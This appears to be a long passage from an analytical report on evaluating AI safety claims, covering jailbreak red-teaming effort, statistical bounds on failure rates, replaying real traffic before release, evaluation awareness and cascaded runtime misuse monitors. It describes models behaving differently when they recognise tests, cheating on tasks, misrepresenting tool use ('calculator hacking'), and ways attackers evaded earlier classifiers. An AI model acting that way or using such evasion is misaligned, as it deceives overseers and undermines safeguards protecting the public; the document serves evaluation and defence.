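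Red-teaming results also depend on which requests are tested, because a system could do badly by helping with harmless ones. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and chose not to pool results across incompatible protocols. They recommend that testers decide before they start how many attempts they will allow, and report results for that number of attempts.

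Little can be concluded from a bare rate, as the published figures on Fable 5 show. They don't contradict one another, because each counts something different. Besides the 5% from its own attacker, Anthropic reports that an outside partner got the model to comply with 0% of harmful single-message hacking requests, even with 30 public jailbreaks. 0DIN, a firm that collects jailbreaks, found that 11 from its catalogue worked before the model's suspension cut the test short. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* used 7,826 harmful goals across ten categories.

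For the same reason, comparing Anthropic's 5% with OpenAI's figures doesn't show that Fable 5 is safer than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is decent evidence that Astra does better than Sol on OpenAI's test set, but it doesn't establish how Astra would do on Anthropic's tasks.

### What it costs to break a system

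By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's (2025) coverage of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If a red team always succeeds, we can't use its success to tell a good system from a bad one, but we might be able to use the time it takes. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also depended on the type of harm, with jailbreaks taking 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

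Showing how hard a system is to break seems a more realistic goal for red-teaming than showing that it is unbreakable. A developer can claim that people of a stated skill would need at least a stated amount of effort to break it. Anthropic, for example, expected the classifiers that guard Fable 5 against hacking requests to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

Several teams tested those safeguards, though many worked on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5. The most serious outcome they looked for was a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most or all tasks in a domain. The table also includes AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as reported by The Decoder.

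| Testers and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied |
| AISI, Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers within hours; later some multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Public bounty, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for individual tasks, none universal |
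| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs, mainly the Opus 4.8 variant | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five days on another approach | One difficult task and several simpler ones, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, mainly the Opus 4.8 variant | About 20 hours | None, on a ransomware task |

These hours don't show which of the two companies has stronger safeguards. AISI warned that its time on Fable 5 was neither a measure of relative robustness nor comparable with its tests of other safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing window. The results also show why an estimate of the time needed to break a safeguard should define a break. AISI got single answers from Fable 5 within hours, which would refute an estimate of "several days" if one harmful answer counts as a break, but not if a break means reliably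 completing a long attack.

The bounty's 100,000 attempts are less impressive than they look, because they averaged 36 seconds each over 1,000 hours. People submitted many related attempts and learned from the earlier ones, so two successes don't mean that 1 attempt in 50,000 works. Counting participants or teams would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't give that number. It acknowledges that participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers might do.

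Computing time is also a poor substitute for skill. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI used jailbreaks from the automated search to improve the safeguards, but the size of that search would have been a bad guide to how long the system could resist AISI.

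A successful attack puts an upper limit on the time needed to break a model. When AISI breaks GPT-5.5 in six hours, people with its skill and access need at most about six hours, though a luckier team could be faster. Only the time that a team spends without success supports a lower limit, and only for people no better than that team.

Differences in access make it harder to compare red-teamers with real attackers. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it versions of the model with some guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitor safety. An outsider without these would probably need longer than AISI did. But outsiders may have months to try, and there may be thousands of them.

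The chemistry company could therefore report, for example, "Four experienced red-teamers with ordinary customer access worked for ten days without getting the recipe. Given ten deliberately flawed versions of the assistant, they found the flaw in nine, each within two days." Unlike "We red-teamed the assistant extensively," this lets readers judge whether likely attackers are more skilled or more patient than those four people.

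The work of finding a jailbreak also has to be done only once. If someone spends ten days finding a way to get the recipe and posts the method online, everyone else can copy it in minutes. Anthropic plans for this by promising to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Like suspending an account, an update doesn't stop anyone who already has the recipe.

### Which decisions this supports

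One reproduced failure is enough to block a release if the decision depends on a claim that no input causes a failure. If the company's own red team has gotten the recipe from the assistant, the company can't justify publishing the weights by claiming that nobody can get it. When the decision allows some failures, as it usually does for a monitored release, the company also has to consider how serious the failure is and how easily others could repeat it.

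In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about what a found failure shows. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and the company disabled the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order seemed to rest on a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other public models could find these vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House report, thought it showed "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

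Anthropic was right that a narrow jailbreak doesn't refute the claim that testers had found no universal one. But that claim didn't rule out harmful inputs, so it couldn't settle whether this failure was tolerable. Anthropic later pointed out that there was no agreed scale for judging that. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others had begun work on a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

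A found failure also gives the developer a good starting point for a repair, because the developer knows which input to test afterwards. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work, and it also runs new automated searches. Both are necessary. If the old jailbreaks fail, those particular weaknesses have been fixed, but new searches may find others. AISI, for example, expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to uncover methods similar to the ones OpenAI had fixed. 0DIN's count of working jailbreaks fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, which shows progress against a catalogue of known attacks but is weaker evidence about attacks outside it.

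For a monitored release, a company can compare the effort an attack takes with the effort attackers are likely to make. Ten days of expert work might deter most people who want the recipe out of curiosity, but perhaps not an organised group that has no other source for it. Knowing the effort required helps the company decide how closely to watch accounts and how quickly it must be able to fix a vulnerability. The estimate doesn't apply to released weights, which anyone can retrain. It also doesn't give a failure rate for next month's traffic, because the red team chose inputs to break the assistant, while most customers ask ordinary questions, such as ones about chemistry homework.

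## Test sets and simulated deployment: bounding a failure rate

To estimate the failure rate on next month's traffic, the chemistry company has to sample inputs instead of searching for ones that cause failures. It then has to count the failures, use the count to bound the failure rate, and explain why the sampled inputs resemble what users will send. Published tests often report only the count. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval.

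### What a clean test shows

Let Q be the distribution that the test inputs come from. Each trial draws one input from Q, takes one answer and checks it, so it fails with probability R(Q), the average failure rate on Q. If n trials are independent, the chance that none of them fails is

(1 − R(Q))^n.

Suppose all n answers turn out to be harmless. A very low failure rate would explain that result, but so would a somewhat higher rate and some luck. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression above equal to 0.05 and solving for R(Q) gives an upper limit of

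1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table uses this formula and Kaur's calculations of how often a clean run would happen by luck.

| Independent prompts, no failures | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
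| 2,100 | 0.14% (1 in 701) | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% (1 in 33,000) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A run with no failures on 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but poor evidence against 1 in 1,000, because a model with the lower rate would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

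The chemistry company wanted at most 1 in 1.2 million attempts to get the recipe to succeed. To show this with a clean test, it would need about 3.6 million independent attempts. It receives 12,000 a year, so collecting them would take 300 years. (Failures this rare need other methods.)

The probability that the true rate is below the limit also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test, so the 5% convention doesn't guarantee that this probability is 95%. A test with a few failures still gives a limit, but a higher one. With 520 prompts, one failure raises the limit from 0.57% to about 0.9%.

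The formula assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses 20% of them, a clean run limits only the rate of failures the judge can catch, so the company should divide 0.57% by 0.8 to get a limit of 0.72% for all failures. The prompts also have to be new to the model. If developers retrain the assistant until it passes a particular set of 520 prompts, another clean run on that set shows little except that the retraining worked. For this reason, Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access.

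Comparing the failure rates of two versions of a model takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%. So a company that tests an upgrade on a few hundred prompts and finds "no significant difference" has learned very little about whether the upgrade is safer or more dangerous.

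### Related prompts and repeated answers

Test prompts are rarely independent. People often write them by rewording a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one wording is more likely to refuse the others. Suppose the prompts come in groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The effective sample size is then

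n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 520 prompts in groups of 10, with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. In groups of 25, they are equivalent to about 153. If ρ = 1, groups of 10 are equivalent to only 52 independent prompts, because nine of the ten answers in each group add no information.

Putting 274 into the zero-failure formula raises the limit from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide only. The effective sample size comes from an approximation to the variance of an estimate, not from the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends reporting the exact limit for the original count together with one from a model of the grouping, such as the beta-binomial distribution. With groups of 10 and ρ = 0.1, a beta-binomial model gives a limit of about 0.82%. Choosing ρ is also difficult, because it can't be estimated from a test with no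 failures. The company would have to take it from an earlier test with failures, or assume a cautiously high value.

Kaur found a different counting problem in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 held-out prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that the model's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 4/328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

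But users receive individual answers, and the model gave 1,640 of them. The card doesn't report how many were harmful. If one bad answer was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four failed prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the sample. For one of those prompts, the card reports that about half of the sampled answers went wrong. The five answers to each prompt are also related, so the 1,640 answers aren't independent trials.

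The two rates can differ by much more than this. If q(x) = 0.1 on every prompt, the model's failure rate per answer is 10%. Its per-prompt rate, the share of prompts with at least one failure, is 41% if the tester samples five answers to each prompt and 99.5% with fifty. As with attack success rates, a per-prompt rate means little unless the tester also states the number of answers. The per-answer rate is better for customers who ask once. For an attacker who keeps pressing "regenerate", the company should use the per-prompt rate with as many answers as the attacker could plausibly request.

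### From test prompts to real traffic

So far the limit applies only to Q. Let P be the distribution of inputs in deployment. A clean test, however large, places no limit on R(P) unless the company adds an assumption that connects P to Q.

Suppose the company tests the assistant on typed requests for the recipe, and the assistant refuses them all. It might still supply the recipe whenever the request is in an uploaded file. If every attacker uses files, the failure rate on attacks would then be 100%, and the test would have found no failures whether it used 520 typed prompts or 520 million.

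The simplest linking assumption is that no input is more than w times as likely in deployment as in the test, so that P(x) ≤ w·Q(x) for every x. Then

R(P) = Σ P(x)·q(x) ≤ Σ w·Q(x)·q(x) = w·R(Q).

If w = 5, an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate in the test becomes 2.9% in deployment. The inequality can't be tightened in general, as the keyhole version of the assistant shows. When its odd phrase became 100 times as common, w was 100 and the failure rate rose exactly 100-fold.

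The assumption is demanding because it must hold for every input. If users can send something that the test could never have included, no finite w satisfies it. The company can relax the assumption by allowing a share δ of deployment traffic to violate it. Even if the model fails on all of that share, R(P) is at most w·R(Q) + δ. If 2% of next month's messages will use a new upload feature that the test left out, the limit rises from 2.9% to 4.9%.

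Nobody can measure P(x)/Q(x) for each possible message, so testers compare kinds of message. If the company knows the failure rate for each kind and how common each kind is in use, it can weight the rates by frequency. Yu and colleagues recommend this, and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in weighted risk. They also suggest borrowing safety margins from engineering when extrapolating to deployment, which is roughly what w provides. Weighting helps only if messages of the same kind fail at similar rates in the test and in use, so weighting by topic won't help if the failures depend on file format.

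Kaur compared two popular test sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 against one another but only about 0.06 against the real queries. By some measures, the two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both adds little coverage of the kinds of prompts in between.

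This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary users, which they weren't designed to do. Their prompts could still closely resemble what attackers send, but Kaur can't tell because there seems to be no large public collection of real attack traffic. The scores also don't give a value for w, because a model may refuse one sentence and fail on another that is almost identical.

### Replaying real conversations

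A developer that already has users can take its test inputs from their conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples a user message from recent traffic, keeps the conversation up to that point, and replaces the old model's reply with one from the model awaiting release. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the familiar ones. The share of new replies with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release.

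The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results. After each release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to compare forecasts with outcomes. They fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

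Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of a category and a release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. Any method that identifies the common kinds will therefore produce a high correlation. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

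Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had caused failures before. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because the prompts about extremism had a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so predicted no change. When the researchers added the categories that have no challenging prompts, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

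A developer can't know before release which rates will change by that much, so the results for all 27 comparable cases also matter. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the challenging prompts in 16.

Testing a model on prompts chosen for their difficulty can give a misleading estimate of how often it fails on ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on challenging prompts about non-violent crime. The researchers used the record of earlier models to convert such scores into forecasts, which gave 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies for this category. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate on ordinary traffic was 11.4.

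### What the forecasts got wrong

Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would predict each rate better than assuming it was unchanged from the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company that expects little change might do as well by using the previous model's rates, though it couldn't foresee a new problem that way.

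The comparison with challenging prompts had a better result (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat it as confirmatory. They had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in their analysis that had both favoured the simulation.

The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 had done this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2.

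To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The inputs and the model were the same, so any difference from its real failure rates had to come from the simulation's software and tools. These explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replica of the production environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves customers, and say they have since addressed it.

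That factor of 2.5 plays the same role as w. OpenAI measured how much the failure rates changed when the conversations came from GPT-5.4's users instead of GPT-5.2's, so it didn't have to bound the likelihood of every possible message. Its linking assumption is that the next change in traffic will be about as mild, which is plausible for a routine upgrade but much less so when a model gains a new tool. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about such changes.

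Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing, and an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses in replays of 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a judging model shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

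Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones. The researchers tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI traffic, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. This is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but not for verifying a developer's claim of a small improvement.

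Replay also can't find faults that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't find faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a replay of 200,000 of the chemistry company's messages would include only about 20 attempts to get the recipe, because these make up 1 in 10,000 of its messages. If the new assistant refused all 20, the upper limit on its failure rate against attackers would still be 14%.

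The company should therefore replay its past attacks as a separate sample and report its failure rate on them separately. Like a retest of old jailbreaks, this replay gives weak evidence about new attacks, because the replayed messages are fixed while real attackers will adjust to what the new assistant refuses.

### When the model recognises the test

A test prompt can match real traffic in topic, language and length and still be a poor guide to behaviour in deployment, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness weakens the evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour, and in that case a larger sample won't help. If every test input contains a cue that real messages lack, the test distribution gives real messages a probability of zero, and no finite w relates the two distributions.

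*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like ones. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims it will scheme in at most 10% of real ones. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real runs and the claim is false.

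An average score can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two models. One shows the behaviour in every test-like context and in no deployment-like one, and the other shows it half the time in both. Averaged over equal numbers of each context, both score 50%. To detect the difference, a tester has to vary the context on purpose and compare the results. Even without this comparison, a failure during a test proves that the model can fail under those conditions, and an upper limit on the failure rate still holds if the test makes failures more likely than real use does.

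Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a mixture of test and real-use transcripts. Their scores for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each closed family from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

Models often don't mention that they have noticed they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. A tester who relied on the models' remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such remarks to compare another developer's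 safety tests with its real traffic. It found similar rates of these remarks in both, except on a jailbreak test, but cautions that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware.

Examining a model's internal activity avoids some of this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open-weight models studied. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's method for translating internal activity into text revealed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real chats.

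The latest such figure for an Anthropic model is higher, though it comes from a different procedure. In the company's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell which way to correct the audit's results.

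The evidence on effects is mixed:

- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a 2026 study in which awareness that models put into words had limited effect on what they did.
- In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.
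- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. Six models did worse on safety tests for agents than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one.

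The effect can go in either direction, so a developer can't just assume that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour and add a margin. If the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 holds up, reassuring results from 2025 are weak evidence about a model released this autumn.

A capability test can also give a misleading result when the model recognizes it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. Its score on those questions therefore did not measure its skill at web research.

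### How far replay avoids the problem

Replayed conversations contain few of the cues that reveal a test, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each conventional test suite as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. Many of the mistakes on real traffic involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so some of the chemistry company's customers who want homework help will probably look like testers.

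The researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight in general, such as what a grader might want. This reasoning appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

This is strong evidence that replay removes most of the difference, but in this experiment GPT-5.2 replayed its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that regenerating up to nine of the last messages in a conversation did not remove the traces of the model that originally produced it, and that those traces affected whether other models took the conversation for a test. They compared models from different companies, and two successive models from one company probably write more alike.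 A developer can check by measuring how often the new model takes conversations replayed from the older model for tests.

After release, the company can sample its real traffic instead. It no longer needs an assumption about w, except to cover later changes in traffic, and the model has no artificial test to recognise. Williams and colleagues treat this measurement as part of the method because it shows whether the forecast was reliable. A developer can learn from faults like calculator hacking and do better next time, but every recipe failure counted this way has already reached a user.

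## Runtime monitors: judging one input at a time

A runtime monitor can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Suppose the chemistry company adds a filter that reads each of the assistant's answers and withholds any that seem to contain the recipe. The filter judges one answer at a time, but the company can only describe its accuracy with averages, such as "it catches 95% of recipes and wrongly blocks 1 harmless answer in 1,000". Both rates come from particular collections of test cases, so the evidence for trusting a monitor supports a per-distribution claim.

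A filter with a 5% miss rate might miss each recipe 1 time in 20, like the leaky assistant, or it might always catch most wordings and always miss the rest, like the keyhole assistant. Trained classifiers are usually closer to the keyhole assistant because they tend to give the same text the same score each time.

### From a score to a block

Most misuse monitors produce a score, and software blocks the answer if the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

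The first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At each token, it multiplies the activations a by learned weights w and adds a constant b. This raw score, w·a + b, can be converted into a probability of harm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. A single odd token could push the score up, so the system uses a moving average of the scores over recent tokens.

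If the average passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange (the input and the answer so far) to a second classifier, a smaller language model that Anthropic fine-tuned for this job. It then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the final score passes a second threshold, the system blocks the rest of the answer. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The first threshold can be low because escalating a harmless exchange only uses some computing time, whereas blocking one deprives a customer of an answer.

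Anthropic's earlier design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the input and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. The newer system judges the answer together with its input, which makes it harder for attackers to find disguises that work. It also needs 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's more recent implementation of the old design.

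A system can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. To compare the expected losses from sending and withholding an answer, developers need to know how likely harm is at each score. They rarely do, so they often start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. The threshold chosen this way then determines the miss rate.

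False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a monitor that flags 0.05% of it has a false alarm rate of at most about 0.05%. Misses are hidden among the answers the monitor passes, so testers have to write or collect harmful cases to measure the miss rate. If the monitor catches all of 60 independent harmful cases, the 3/n rule for clean tests supports a miss rate below about 5%.

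Even the false-alarm rate depends on the traffic. Anthropic set the thresholds of two monitor designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073%, almost twice the 0.038% refused by a newer design that judged whole exchanges.

A developer may move the boundary between allowed and blocked inputs a long way, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, an update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which can reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic also checked that the new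 classifier still generally triggered on harmful content, but we can't tell from the 85% figure alone whether it misses more of that content than before.

### Why most alarms are false

Say the assistant, without its filter, would leak the recipe in 1 of every 10,000 answers. That is 12,000 leaks in a year of 120 million answers. The filter catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers:

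| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the recipe | 11,400 | 600 | 12,000 |
| Harmless | 119,988 | 119,868,012 | 119,988,000 |

Only 11,400 of the 131,388 flagged answers contain the recipe, so 91% of alarms are false. The filter correctly passes 99.9% of harmless answers, but there are 9,999 harmless answers for every leak. A flag multiplies the odds of a leak by 950 (0.95/0.001), from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 10.5.

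When a model is safer, each alarm is less likely to be genuine. If the assistant leaked only once in a million answers, the same filter would still raise about 120,000 false alarms a year but only 114 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 1,050 would be genuine.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. A 9% chance of a leak is more than enough reason to withhold an answer, but a poor reason to close someone's account, because the company would punish about ten innocent customers for every guilty one. If staff reviewed every flag, they would have to read 360 a day. The company could block flagged answers automatically and apply a stricter test, such as a second classifier or human review, before acting against a customer.

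### What gets through

In the table, 600 leaks in 120 million answers get past the filter. That is the model's failure rate multiplied by the filter's miss rate:

0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

This calculation is correct if 5% is the miss rate on the leaks that actually occur. To see why the condition matters, let m(x) be the chance that the monitor misses a harmful answer to input x. The rate of harmful answers that reach users is

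E[q(x) × m(x)], for x drawn from D.

This equals R(D) times an average of m(x) that weights each input in proportion to the failures it causes. The miss rate from a test set is also an average of m(x), but its weights depend on which harmful cases the testers included.

Suppose the filter misses 1% of plainly worded recipes and 41% of disguised ones. On a test set with nine plain recipes for every disguised one, the miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. If nine out of ten real leaks are disguised, the miss rate in use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 41% = 37%. The rate of leaks that reach users then rises from 5 to 37 in a million, with no change to the filter or to the model's overall failure rate. The linking assumption behind "5 in a million" is that the test's mix of harmful cases matches the mix in use.

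Even 5 in a million means 600 leaks a year, whereas this company wanted at most a 1% chance of any. It couldn't collect enough harmful cases to show that the filter alone achieves this, so it also needs the model to refuse nearly all attempts itself. (How much the two safeguards achieve together depends on whether they fail on the same inputs.)

### Attackers look for the misses

A 5% miss rate means that a filter has a 5% chance of missing one harmful case chosen at random from the test distribution, but an attacker can try many times. If each new disguise independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 14 has a 51% chance of finding one that works, and 90 tries raise the chance to 99%. Once the attacker has a disguise that the filter always misses, the filter's miss rate against that attacker is 100% for as long as they use it.

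A monitor has an average miss rate and a worst-case miss rate, which is the largest value of m(x). A test on a fixed set of attacks estimates the average. Cunningham and colleagues tested their best probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. But a real attacker would respond to the probe's decisions, which the people who wrote those attacks weren't doing.

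Live red-teaming gets closer to the worst case. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the full system. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the relevant detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack that did this for all eight.

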